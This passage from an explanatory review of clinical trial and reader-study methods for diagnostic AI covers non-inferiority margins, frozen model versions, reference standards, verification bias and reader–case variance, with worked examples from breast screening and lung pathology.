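The trial succeeds with a margin of 10 points but fails with a margin of 4. With the 10-point margin, the team can truthfully report that the AI was non-inferior and that the difference was not statistically significant. But the best estimate is that a programme with 800 cancers a year would miss cancer in 32 more women annually, and the data are compatible with about 70 more.

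A 10-point margin is too loose here because the second radiologist in the earlier table adds only 8 points. An AI that did nothing would leave one radiologist finding 80%, a loss of 8 points, and would still count as non-inferior in a large enough trial. The margin must therefore be smaller than the comparison method's known advantage. Drug researchers often allow a new treatment to lose no more than half of that advantage, which would give a margin of 4 points here. The margin should also reflect the loss patients would accept in exchange for a real benefit, such as shorter waits.

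Tighter margins require larger trials. If the two methods were truly equal, and only one of them read each woman's mammogram, a trial would need about 21,000 women per group to have an 80% chance of success with a 10-point margin, and about 130,000 with a 4-point margin. Having both methods read the same mammograms usually reduces the number, but a loose margin is still tempting.

The units can also make a margin look tighter than it is. At 8 cancers per 1,000 women, a loss of 1 per 1,000 is about one in seven of the cancers that two radiologists find. The MASAI trial applied its margin to interval cancers, where a loss of 1 per 1,000 would be an even larger relative difference.

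Running a trial sloppily usually makes superiority harder to show, but it can make non-inferiority easier to show. If staff mistakenly gave half of the women in the AI group a second human reading, a true loss of 4 points would look like a loss of about 2.

### Randomizing clinicians and counting patients

Researchers typically randomize groups, such as the clinicians in a given hospital, and then measure patients' outcomes (Chen and Oberst, 2025, *Just Trial Once*). If they instead assign the AI patient by patient, it may also affect the unassisted readings, because a radiologist who has spent the morning with it may read differently without it in the afternoon.

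Randomizing clinicians gives a trial fewer independent comparisons than it has patients. If 10 radiologists each read for 200 patients, the trial has 2,000 patients but has randomized only 10 people. If the three best radiologists all ended up in the AI group, the AI could look helpful even if it had no effect. The analysis has to allow for differences between clinicians as well as between patients.

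The team must also decide whether to average the effect over radiologists or over patients. Suppose one radiologist reads mammograms for 9,000 patients and gains no accuracy from the AI, while another reads them for 1,000 patients and gains 10 percentage points. The average gain is 5 points over radiologists but only 1 point over patients. A hospital deciding whether to buy the AI probably cares about the average over patients, while a team studying how people use AI may care about the average over radiologists.

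### Freezing the AI version

Researchers normally keep the AI software unchanged during a trial so that the result applies to one version. If the manufacturer updates it halfway through and the average gain in accuracy is 4 points, both versions may have added 4 points, or the old one may have added nothing and the new one 8.

Freezing a language model involves fixing its settings and the software around it, as well as noting its name. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026) evaluated TrialGPT 2.0, which matches patients to clinical trials they could join. For most of its tests, the team fixed the code, prompts, underlying model, text-generation settings, retrieval setup, and policy for deciding what counts as a match. For tests on new patients, the team used a list of trials refreshed every week and recorded the other components. The team recommends treating any substantive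 change as a new version that needs local revalidation before clinical use.

Some companies offer dated versions of a model that researchers can keep using. In a study at two Nigerian clinics, health workers drafted care plans and could revise them after feedback from a language model. According to the AEA RCT Registry, the team used the September 12, 2024 version of OpenAI's o1-mini in every case from January 30 to May 26, 2025, by which time it was more than eight months old.

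*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), a paper on school trials, points out that a result can remain valid for the model version tested while becoming less informative about the version in use. It also notes that a tool's purpose and main functions change more slowly than the model inside it. Researchers who record both the model version and how people used it can therefore learn something across updates.

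Rosenthal and colleagues object to freezing language models. A model's behaviour changes with what users type, even when its parameters stay the same, and results also depend on the interface, users' training, and any other AI in the clinic. They propose treating this whole system as the intervention and letting it change during the trial in response to feedback. They accept that image-based diagnosis would benefit less from this approach, and that the risks may outweigh the benefits in uses such as surgical robotics.

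Such a trial can usefully show whether a hospital that keeps updating its AI does better than one without AI, but not which version helped. It also still needs a comparison group running at the same time. Rosenthal and colleagues would also allow deployments without one, which would bring back the problem that affected the before-and-after studies of CAD. Freezing the AI is the better default for measuring how a particular assistant affects diagnosis.

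Platform trials are a compromise between keeping an AI fixed throughout a trial and updating it. According to *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, researchers can use one master protocol to add new versions of an AI as extra groups and retire old ones under rules set in advance. Each version stays fixed while it is being compared.

Another option is to reuse data from an earlier trial. Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models*, consider AI that picks out high-risk patients for an intervention such as an extra scan. When the old and new versions both pick a patient, the earlier result still applies, so a new trial mainly needs patients whom only the new version picks. This cut enrolment by 46.6% in simulated breast-screening trials, but the reduction depends on how much the versions' picks overlap.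 Of the 5% of mammograms that one model ranked as riskiest, an earlier model trained to predict cancer also picked 46.6%, while one trained to assess breast density picked only 2.5%.

The method assumes that clinicians follow both versions' recommendations in the same way. This is reasonable when a high score automatically leads to a scan, but much less so for diagnostic assistance, where the study is testing how clinicians respond.

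Chen and Oberst estimate a range for the effect of an untested model, allowing for the possibility that clinicians trust a more accurate model more. They assume that greater accuracy never makes a given output more harmful, and that clinicians act as if they had no AI when it raises no alert. Suppose a hospital has tested an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If it wants a more accurate alarm that goes off less often, the old trial contains similar patients with and without alerts, so researchers can estimate a minimum benefit. If it wants an alarm that goes off more often, the old trial has no evidence on how alerts would affect the newly flagged patients.

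Radiologists in Taplin's study caught fewer unmarked cancers with computer-aided detection (CAD) than without it, which casts doubt on the assumption that a missing alert doesn't affect a clinician's diagnosis. Researchers can test this assumption by comparing trial groups that use different models, looking only at patients neither model would flag. They can also compare a group that uses a model with a group that has no AI, looking only at patients the model would not flag. Chen and Oberst therefore recommend including more than one model in a trial.

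### What authors should report

Research teams have agreed on checklists for reporting many of these decisions. Four of them cover different kinds of AI study.

| Checklist | Kind of study | What authors should state, among other things |
|---|---|---|
| SPIRIT-AI | Plan for a randomized trial | AI version, intended users, how its output should affect decisions, plans for analysing its errors |
| CONSORT-AI | Report of a randomized trial | AI version and any change during the trial, how its output affected decisions, results of any error analysis |
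| DECIDE-AI | Early, small-scale use with real patients | Users' training, changes to the AI during the study, how often and why users departed from its advice |
| STARD-AI | Test of an AI's diagnostic accuracy | Where the data came from, who labelled them, how the team built the AI and tested it on outside data |

*Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents SPIRIT-AI, which adds 15 items to an older checklist for all trials. The older checklist already includes the reason for the choice of comparison group and whether the trial tests superiority, equivalence or non-inferiority. Researchers should also explain how clinicians should act on the AI's output. For example, if a skin-cancer tool gives a percentage, the protocol should state the percentage at which a doctor would remove the lesion.

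Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020) present the companion list, CONSORT-AI, in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*. Under CONSORT-AI, trial reports should describe any difference between how clinicians were meant to use the AI and how they did, which would have been valuable in studies of CAD. The group left out AI that keeps learning during use because it knew of no real examples in healthcare at the time. Reports of trials with a changing language model therefore have to go beyond the list.

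The newer STARD-AI dates from 2025. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* describes its emphasis on the origin and labelling of data, external testing and fairness. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines* warns that STARD-AI's length may discourage authors from using it and that it will need regular updates.

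Completing a checklist does not show that an AI is clinically useful, as *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* points out. The trial with the 10-point margin could satisfy every item. To judge whether a comparison is fair, reviewers can use QUADAS-C, a 2021 tool for studies that compare the accuracy of two or more tests. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* says the tool can be used for comparisons of an AI with a clinician, one AI with another, and assisted with unassisted reading. Reviewers check, for instance, whether the same patients had both tests or were randomly assigned to one, and whether people interpreting one test knew the result of the other.

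## Deciding who was right: the reference standard

A reference standard should be more accurate than the people and software that researchers are testing. Every standard has some errors, and these can hide a real benefit of AI assistance or create a false one.

### Four ways to establish the truth

For cancer, the usual reference standard is a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a tissue sample. Pathologists can disagree, however. *Taking a closer look* (Noack, Antweiler and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which three experienced breast pathologists, working independently, agreed on only 59.8% of cases. A bigger problem is that doctors cannot justify a biopsy for everyone, so biopsy results mostly come from patients who already looked ill.

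For the others, researchers wait and count anyone who later turns out to have the disease as a missed case. Waiting too briefly leaves out slow-growing disease, while waiting too long adds disease that was not there at the time. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's AI on 115,973 British mammograms with 39 months of follow-up. The first radiologist to read each mammogram had a sensitivity of 43.7%, against 54.1% for the AI. Lehman's American radiologists reached about 87% without CAD, but her team followed women for a year at most. Much of the gap between the two groups of radiologists probably comes from the longer British follow-up, which adds cancers that nobody could have seen on the day.

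A later, better test can also settle the diagnosis, but often only some patients have it. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study that checked lung scans for blood clots against angiography, an X-ray of the blood vessels. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, only 57 had angiography. The researchers counted the other 74 as healthy if no clot was found during follow-up. A patient whose small clot dissolved on its own could therefore be counted as healthy, even though angiography could have found the clot.

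Many conditions have no definitive test, so researchers ask a panel of experts to review each patient's records. Some panels have two experts judge each case independently, with a third as tie-breaker when they disagree. Independent first judgements keep a forceful expert from swaying the others. *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Kellerhuis, Jenniskens and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 318 studies that used panels. Only 8% used a tie-breaker, 27% had the experts discuss every case together, and about a fifth did not explain how the panel reached its decisions.

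The typical weakness of an expert panel is that another panel might have decided differently. Noack and colleagues ran a trial at two German out-of-hours practices to test whether doctors diagnose better after reading a medical history that the patient has entered in an app. The app did not suggest diagnoses. Two experienced general practitioners reviewed the records of 986 patients, and at least one of their diagnoses matched in 68.0% of cases. A third found that another 77 pairs of diagnoses meant nearly the same thing, which raised agreement to 75.8%. Some of the remaining disagreement was about labels, because one expert tended to record symptoms and the other the underlying illness. The treating doctors matched the panel in 57.6% of cases with the app's history and 59.1% without it.

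Judges agree far more often when they only have to mark answers to scripted cases. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, three judges reached a kappa of about 0.90, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

When a panel of experts decides the correct diagnosis, its errors usually shrink the measured effect of an AI. Suppose that each case has two possible answers, that the panel is right 90% of the time, and that its errors are unrelated to the doctors'. Unaided doctors who are right in 70% of cases will match the panel in 66% (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1). Doctors who are right in 80% of cases with the AI will match the panel in 74%. The 10-point gain is therefore measured as 8 points, or as 5 if the panel is right only 75% of the time. If the panel and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, the bias can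 instead favour the AI.

Some researchers drop the cases on which experts disagree. Kellerhuis and colleagues strongly advise against this, because it removes the hardest patients and makes the test look better than it is. Recording how certain each expert is would be more informative, but only about 5% of the studies did so. Later information also helps the panel. *Symptom checkers* recommends waiting for a set period and then having a panel review what happened to the patient. In the German trial, the experts could see patients' answers to a survey two to three weeks after the visit, though about 30% of patients did not reply.

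### Hiding the answers from the panel

The FDA says that panel members should not also be readers in the study. They should not see the AI's diagnosis either, because they may adopt it, and the AI is then scored against its own answer. This is called incorporation bias. Suppose the records leave the diagnosis open in 20 of 100 cases. If seeing the AI's answer leads the panel to agree with it in 15 of those cases instead of 10, the AI's measured accuracy rises by 5 percentage points although its diagnoses are no better.

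The clinicians' diagnoses also have to be hidden from the panel. Clinicians in the AI group may have copied the software, so their answers would partly reveal the AI's.

In 18% of the studies that Kellerhuis and colleagues reviewed, the panel saw the result of the test under evaluation. Experts with more information may reach better diagnoses, but the result may also sway them. Kellerhuis and colleagues recommend withholding it, because it is hard to predict which effect will be larger. A compromise is for the panel to decide twice, first without the result and then with it. In *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013) found that two of the 81 studies they reviewed did this. The first decision can serve as the reference standard, and the number of changed decisions shows how much the result sways experts.

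Knowing who gave an answer can also influence a panel. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* (Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 461 urgent-care visits in which reviewers rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77.1% of cases and the physicians' in 67.1%. The reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI, so their opinions of AI may explain part of the difference.

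Deleting the diagnoses from the records may not be enough to ensure a fair comparison. Noack and colleagues removed diagnoses and treatments, but the files still contained the histories from the app. One group of patients had used the app before seeing the doctor and the other had used it afterwards, when they reported fewer complaints, so the panel judged the two groups on different information. An AI assistant could cause a similar problem by prompting clinicians to ask about and record different symptoms. Test results and later events are less likely to be affected, if both groups get the same tests and follow-up.

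### Agreement in 102,059 virtual visits

Some researchers use the treating clinician's own diagnosis as the reference standard, even when the clinician has seen the AI's answer. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Virtual Primary Care* (Zeltzer, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) covers 102,059 online visits to an American practice affiliated with K Health, the company that developed the AI and funded the study. Before each visit, the software asked the patient about 25 questions and gave a ranked list of up to five possible diagnoses. The clinician saw the list at the start of the visit, talked to the patient by text or video, and then recorded a diagnosis. That diagnosis was on the list in 84.2% of visits and ranked first in 60.9%.

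These figures measure agreement, not accuracy. A clinician and an AI can agree because both are right or because the clinician has accepted a wrong suggestion. If the clinicians had copied the AI's top suggestion every time, agreement would have been 100% no matter how often the AI was wrong.

The study also reports that retraining the AI on six conditions raised its accuracy, again measured as agreement with the clinicians, from 96.6% to 98.0%. The new training data came from the same practice, so the AI was learning to predict the decisions of clinicians who had seen the earlier version's lists. Agreement could therefore rise even if nobody's diagnoses improved.

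Zeltzer's team recognized the problem and asked three other clinicians to diagnose 220 of the patients from the AI's interview, without seeing its list or the treating clinician's diagnosis. All three agreed in 128 cases and two of them in another 73. In those 201 cases, the majority's diagnosis matched the treating clinician's 68.2% of the time and the AI's first choice 64.2% of the time, a difference of only 8 cases. The majority's diagnosis was always somewhere on the AI's list. The comparison excluded the remaining 19 cases, where the panel had no majority. Counting them as mismatches would lower the two rates to 62.3% and 58.6%.

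The panel members had not seen the AI's list, but they picked diagnoses from it about as often as the treating clinicians did. The team took this as a sign that the clinicians had not relied too much on the AI. This is some evidence, but the panel worked only from the AI's interview. The clinicians also talked to the patients, which should have given them more reasons to depart from the list.

The study cannot show whether the AI helped because it had no clinicians working without AI, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. *Complexities and Questions Toward Artificial Intelligence for Diagnostic Support* (Kueper, 2023) adds that the analysis covered only 17.4% of the people who started the AI interview. It also left out visits that ended with a vague diagnosis or with several, which may have been the harder ones. Ba Srada and colleagues recommend that future studies record the AI's suggestion,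 the clinician's decision before and after seeing it, and an independent panel's diagnosis.

### Missed patients who never come to light

Verification bias arises when researchers confirm the true diagnosis mainly for patients whom a test has flagged. Suppose each arm of a randomized trial has 100 ill patients, and unaided doctors find 70 while doctors using an AI find 80. Some of the missed patients are later diagnosed, but the researchers never learn that the rest were ill.

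| | Unaided arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients found | 70 | 80 |
| Missed, diagnosed later | 10 | 7 |
| Missed, never diagnosed | 20 | 13 |
| True sensitivity | 70 of 100, or 70% | 80 of 100, or 80% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 70 of 80, or 87.5% | 80 of 87, or 92% |

The AI has raised sensitivity by 10 percentage points, but the researchers measure a gain of only 4.5. Follow-up was nearly equally thorough in the two arms, finding about a third of the misses in each. But the unaided arm had more misses, so more of them went undetected, which inflated its measured sensitivity more. Levman's objection to the CAD studies rested on the same arithmetic.

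Unequal follow-up can exaggerate the gain instead. If patients reassured by the AI delayed seeing a doctor and none of that arm's 20 misses was discovered, the arm's apparent sensitivity would be 100% and the apparent gain would be 12.5 points.

Researchers can try to correct for verification bias if some of the cleared patients also had the definitive test. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* uses an invented example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer. Counting only the people who had a biopsy gives a sensitivity of 91% (50 of 55) and a specificity of 58% (35 of 60).

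If the people who had biopsies were typical of their groups, about 67 of the 100 people with abnormal scans and 50 of the 400 with normal scans would have cancer. Sensitivity would then be 57% and specificity 91%. But the correction depends heavily on the 5 people with normal scans whose biopsies found cancer. If chance had produced 2 instead of 5, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%. People who have a biopsy despite a normal scan probably also have other warning signs, so they may not be typical. Choosing at random which people with normal scans get the definitive test avoids this second problem, if those chosen accept the test.

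### Interval cancers and harmless disease

Screening trials can avoid having to know the number of hidden cancers by comparing interval cancers, those diagnosed between screening rounds, per 1,000 women screened. In the example above, if all the later diagnoses came before the next screening round, the AI arm had 7 interval cancers and the unaided arm 10, a reduction of 30%. This is close to the true reduction in missed cancers, which was 33% (from 30 to 20). Interval cancers therefore reflect the AI's benefit much better than apparent sensitivity does. They also matter to patients, since women often notice them through symptoms.

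Interval cancers are rare, so a difference between 10 and 7 could easily be chance. Some also grew after the screening, so no reader could have caught them. In MASAI, interval cancers were no more common with AI than without it.

Counting the cancers found at screening gives an answer sooner, but one that is harder to interpret. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists used AI support to read mammograms from 260,739 German women and read those of about 202,000 others without it. They found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, while recall rates were similar. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the comparison is weaker than a randomized one.

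Even if the AI caused the whole difference, the extra cancer found per 1,000 women might have caused symptoms within months, been caught in time at the next screening, or never harmed the woman. Finding a cancer of the last kind is called overdiagnosis, and it exposes women to unnecessary treatment. A biopsy cannot rule out overdiagnosis, because the harmless tumour really is cancer under the microscope. Detecting it therefore counts as a success for the AI and raises the measured sensitivity. The increase in DCIS after clinics adopted CAD raised the same concern.

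Longer follow-up helps to show whether the extra cancers found with AI are ones that would have been found later anyway or ones that are harmless. If the AI only finds cancers earlier, the total in the unaided arm should eventually catch up, but the AI arm will keep its excess if many of the extra cancers are harmless. Researchers can't make this comparison if they give everyone the AI after the first round.

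### Two reading methods on the same patients

In a paired design, such as CADET II, researchers apply two reading methods to the same patients, so differences between groups of patients cannot distort the result. But in breast screening, women whom both methods clear usually have no further tests, so nobody knows how many cancers both methods missed.

In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, radiologists read mammograms without seeing the AI's results, and any mammogram with a high AI score went to a consensus meeting even if the radiologists had cleared it, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that one radiologist plus the AI found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists.

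If these women had 300 cancers, the sensitivities were 87% (261/300) and 83% (250/300). If they had 400, the sensitivities were 65% and 62.5%. The relative sensitivity is 261/250, or 1.04, in both cases because the unknown total cancels out. Its 95% confidence interval was 1.00 to 1.09. The difference in percentage points depends on the unknown total, so a non-inferiority margin for such a study should be a ratio. For example, the team could require the new method to find at least 95% as many cancers as the old one.

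A randomized trial with separate groups can also estimate relative sensitivity. In the worked example of verification bias, dividing the 80 patients found in the AI arm by the 70 found in the unaided arm gives the correct ratio of 1.14, whereas the ratio of the apparent sensitivities is only 1.05. This works if the arms are the same size and have the same number of ill people.

van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof (2021), in *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests*, show how that condition can fail. In a cervical-screening trial, some women took their own samples and others had a clinician take them. More women withdrew from the clinician group, and women who avoid screening tend to have more disease. Suppose both tests catch 80% of ill women, but 20 of the 100 ill women in the clinician group withdraw. The clinicians' test finds 64 cases and the self-taken test finds 80, so the self-taken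 test wrongly looks 25% better.

Their solution is to give everyone who tests positive on one test the other test as well. The relative sensitivity of test A compared with test B is then

(share of B's cases that A also finds) ÷ (share of A's cases that B also finds)

If the self-taken test finds 48 of the 64 cases in the clinicians' group, and the clinicians' test finds 60 of the other group's 80, both shares are 75% and their ratio is 1, as it should be. Withdrawals change the number of cases in a group but not these shares, as long as the ill women who stay are as easy to diagnose as those who leave. An AI trial could have the same problem if women in one arm could refuse to have software read their mammograms.

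Paired studies can still mislead when they compare the two methods by AUC. *Bias in trials comparing paired continuous tests* points out that people with normal results on both tests usually get only a weaker check for disease, so some who are ill count as healthy. If one test gave those ill people higher scores than the other did, those scores would lower its measured AUC even though they were more accurate, and the researchers could choose the worse test.

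Because its radiologists did their initial readings without the AI's results, ScreenTrustCAD could not show how seeing those results changes a radiologist's own reading.

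## Reader studies: the same cases read with and without AI

A reader study, such as the DeepSeeNet study of eye disease, measures how seeing an AI's output changes a clinician's reading of stored cases. In the United States, these studies also affect which products reach the market. Regulations require makers of software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms, chest X-rays and some other images to show that it improves readers' performance. The FDA issued its guidance on how to show this in September 2022, replacing a January 2020 version. The guidance is not binding and does not cover software that triages patients or suggests a diagnosis.

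### Choosing cases and readers

The fairest way to collect cases is to take every eligible patient in sequence from each hospital, so that nobody can choose cases that favor one result. This is usually impractical for a rare disease. At 8 cancers per 1,000 women, a set with 100 cancers would need 12,500 mammograms, and ten radiologists reading each one once with AI and once without would make 250,000 readings. An enriched set of 100 women with cancer and 150 without would need only 5,000 readings.

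The team must not use any cases that helped to develop the AI. The FDA also discourages companies from testing successive versions of their software on the same cases, because developers can unintentionally tune a product to a test set. A company that has to reuse cases should draw them at random from a larger collection that keeps growing, recruit new readers each time, log everyone who opens the data, and show its developers only summary results.

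It is better to recruit readers from several clinics, because those from a single clinic may share habits that other clinicians lack. Readers should practise with the software and the rating scale on cases outside the test set, or the early part of the study will measure how quickly they learn. They should not know how many of the cases are diseased. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* lists this among the uncontroversial features of a good design.

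### Two sessions or one

For software that readers will use from the start of each reading, the usual design is a crossover like the one the DeepSeeNet team used. Each reader interprets a random half of the cases with the AI and the rest without it. In a second session, the halves swap conditions and the cases appear in a new random order. If readers are generally sharper in the second session, the improvement affects both conditions equally and cancels out. The FDA recommends a washout of at least four weeks between sessions and asks companies to support any different gap with data.

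*Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis* reports a competition without this balance, in which 111 radiologists read 50 chest X-rays unaided and then 50 others with AI. Their average score rose from 597 to 619, and their average time fell from 3,279 to 1,926 seconds. This design cannot separate any effect of the AI from the effects of practice on the first 50 cases and a possibly easier second batch.

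Researchers can test second-look software with the cheaper sequential design they used for CAD in working clinics, in which a reader interprets each case without the software and then with it in the same session. People are more consistent over minutes than over months, so there is less random variation. But the second look also gives the reader more time with the case, which may explain some of the gain.

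In the sequential design, readers who expect a second look may also be less thorough at first. To address this, the FDA suggests randomly picking some cases for each reader that will get no second look, and revealing which ones only after the reader has given the unaided diagnosis. Readers then have to treat every unaided diagnosis as possibly final. *Added Value of Deep Learning-based Detection System for Multiple Major Findings* (2021) avoided the sequential design out of concern that reading order or recall might have biased earlier studies of chest X-rays.

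Some teams still use immediate re-reading with few safeguards. In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, six radiologists read each chest X-ray unaided and then with one of two CAD settings. A month later they read each film unaided again, then with the other setting. The team did not randomize the order of the cases or adjust for repeated exposure. But comparing the two unaided readings of each film would show how much seeing it again changes the result.

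### Scoring the answers

Researchers have to decide what counts as a correct answer before the readings begin. Suppose a woman has cancer in her left breast, and a radiologist recalls her because of a harmless spot in the right one. The recall counts as correct if the team scores patients, but as a missed cancer and a false alarm if it scores lesions. A team that scores lesions also needs a rule for how closely a reader's mark must match the true location.

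Whether AI appears to help can depend on the measure. *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI* tested six radiologists looking for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. Their overall detection score was 0.65 without AI and 0.66 with it, a difference that could have been due to chance. But their sensitivity rose from 62.5% to 66.8%, with no detectable loss of specificity.

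### Sharing out the cases

In a fully crossed study, every reader interprets every case with and without the AI, which gives the most statistical power for a given number of cases. In a split-plot study, each group of readers interprets only its own group of cases, again in both conditions.

*A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software* divided 480 prostate MRI scans among 16 radiologists, so each person had 30 scans and each scan had one reader. Each radiologist read 15 scans with AI and 15 without, then reread them four weeks later with the conditions swapped. This kept each radiologist's workload small, but 30 scans give a very rough estimate of how much any one of them gained from AI. Because no two radiologists read the same scans, the team also can't tell whether a poor result reflects a weak reader or a hard set of scans.

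Dividing the cases among readers works best when there are many cases and readers have little time. How much it helps depends on how much of the uncertainty comes from the readers and how much from the cases.

### Why readers and cases are both samples

A hospital that buys an AI will use it with its own radiologists and patients. A study's readers and cases are useful only as samples of the wider populations of radiologists and patients, and a different sample of either would have given a somewhat different result.

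Statisticians usually account for both with a model that Obuchowski and Rockette proposed, which Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, explain. The model treats a reader's measured AUC in one condition as the sum of an overall average, the effect of the condition, the reader's general skill, the reader's particular response to the condition, and chance error. When R readers interpret the same cases with and without AI, the variance of the average difference in AUC is

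(2/R) × [σ²(TR) + σ²(ε) − Cov1 + (R − 1)(Cov2 − Cov3)]

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| R | Number of readers |
| σ²(TR) | Variance due to readers responding differently to the AI |
| σ²(ε) | Variance of the chance error in one reader's AUC in one condition, mainly because the set of cases is limited |
| Cov1 | Covariance of the errors of the same reader in the two conditions |
| Cov2 | Covariance of the errors of two readers in the same condition |
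| Cov3 | Covariance of the errors of two readers in different conditions |

A covariance measures how much two errors rise and fall together. All three covariances can be positive because everyone reads the same cases, so an unusually hard set lowers every score.

The formula comes from comparing each reader with themselves. One reader's gain has a variance of 2[σ²(TR) + σ²(ε) − Cov1]. Cov1 has a minus sign because errors common to both conditions cancel in the subtraction, as does the reader's general skill. Averaging over R readers would divide this variance by R if their gains were independent, but the gains of any two readers have a covariance of 2(Cov2 − Cov3), which averaging does not remove. For example, if the case set contains many cancers that the AI detects well, all the readers will seem to gain more than they would on other patients.

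Suppose σ²(TR) is 0.0002, σ²(ε) − Cov1 is 0.0008, and Cov2 − Cov3 is 0.0001. With 10 readers, the terms in the brackets add up to 0.0002 + 0.0008 + 9 × 0.0001 = 0.0019. Multiplying by 2/10 gives a variance of 0.00038, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.0195. With 20 readers, the standard error falls only to 0.017. Adding more readers without adding cases could not bring it below 0.014, because the variance approaches 2 × 0.0001 as the number of readers grows.

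Adding cases reduces the error terms roughly in proportion. If the figures above describe a set of 200 cases, the options compare as follows.

| Design | Different cases | Readings per condition | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 readers, all reading the same cases | 200 | 2,000 | 0.0195 |
| 20 readers, all reading the same cases | 200 | 4,000 | 0.0170 |
| 10 readers, all reading the same cases | 400 | 4,000 | 0.0145 |
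| Two groups of 5 readers, each with its own 200 cases | 400 | 2,000 | 0.0167 |

For the same amount of reading, doubling the cases reduces the standard error more than doubling the readers. The split-plot design in the last row has a slightly smaller standard error than the fully crossed design with 20 readers and takes half as much reading. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so even the best of these designs could easily miss a true gain of 0.02 in AUC. If σ²(TR) were larger, meaning that the AI helped some readers much more than others, adding readers would help more.

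Researchers can also treat the readers as fixed, which removes σ²(TR) and makes the study look more precise, but the result then applies only to the people who took part. Hillis and Schartz suggest this approach for studies with fewer than four readers. To draw conclusions about readers in general, they suggest using at least four, and preferably more. In one of their examples, based on five radiologists looking for tears in the aorta, a study designed to detect an AUC difference of 0.05 would need 170 cases with six readers or 213 with five. With three readers, even 2,000 cases would not be enough.

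Reader studies with few readers give imprecise estimates of AI's effect. In *Development and evaluation of a deep incremental learning system for mammography*, one of the four radiologists became 20 percentage points more accurate with AI, another gained about 2 points, a third did not change, and the fourth lost 10. The average gain was 3 points, but the 95% confidence interval, based on the variation among these four changes, runs from roughly −17 to +23 points, so the AI could have considerably improved or reduced accuracy.

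### A crossover trial in lung pathology

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study. Eight pathologists at one hospital, four senior and four junior, examined digital slides from 658 cases with and without an AI model called PulmoFoundation. The team randomized the order of the cases and whether each pathologist started with or without AI, and left a four-week washout between the two readings.

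The cases covered four tasks. The pathologists decided whether a tumour in a biopsy had started in the lung or spread there, classified lung cancers by type, and identified the origin of tumours that had spread to the lung. They also judged whether frozen sections, slides that a laboratory prepares quickly during surgery, showed cancer. The team chose frozen sections that were hard to diagnose.

| | Without AI | With AI |
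|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses, all cases | 83.2% | 91.7% |
| Correct diagnoses, frozen sections | 76.8% | 88.0% |
| Median time per case | 95 seconds | 76 seconds |
| Agreement between pathologists (kappa) | 0.55 | 0.76 |

All eight pathologists improved. The junior ones gained 12.5 percentage points on average and the senior ones 4.4.

The odds of a correct diagnosis were 2.31 times as high with AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.13 to 2.51. But the main analysis treated each of the 5,264 pairings of 8 pathologists with 658 cases as a separate unit. An analysis that treated the readers and cases as samples would probably give a much wider interval. The team also reports that AI helped most on the hardest cases, which it defined as those the pathologists often got wrong unaided. Some improvement on these cases would be expected even without AI, because part of their low unaided score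 was due to chance.

Memory of the cases does not seem to explain the gain. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the first session, before anyone had seen a case twice, and the odds ratio was 2.48. This analysis has a different weakness, since it compares one small group of pathologists with another, but both analyses gave about the same estimate.

The AI displayed the right label in 97.7% of the assisted readings, so the pathologists would have done better still if they had copied it every time. In the 120 readings where the label was wrong, the pathologist's final diagnosis matched it 93 times (77.5%). That figure overstates the AI's influence, because in 81 of those 93 readings the pathologist had also given a wrong diagnosis without the AI. In the other 12, the pathologist had been right without it. At most 39 of the 120 unaided diagnoses were right, so at least three in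 ten of the right ones became wrong with the AI.

Some of those changes may be ordinary inconsistency between sessions. The sample is also small. All eight pathologists saw every case, so the 120 wrong labels correspond to only 15 cases. A reader study with a very accurate AI can therefore measure the average gain well but provide little evidence about what happens when the AI is wrong.

### Four commercial tools on the same chest X-rays

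EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* reports a less encouraging result from a 2026 study at the Technical University of Munich, which Lemke and colleagues published in *Academic Radiology*. Five radiologists with one to six years of experience each read 1,861 chest X-rays from 1,200 consecutive patients five times, once unaided and once with each of four commercial AI tools.

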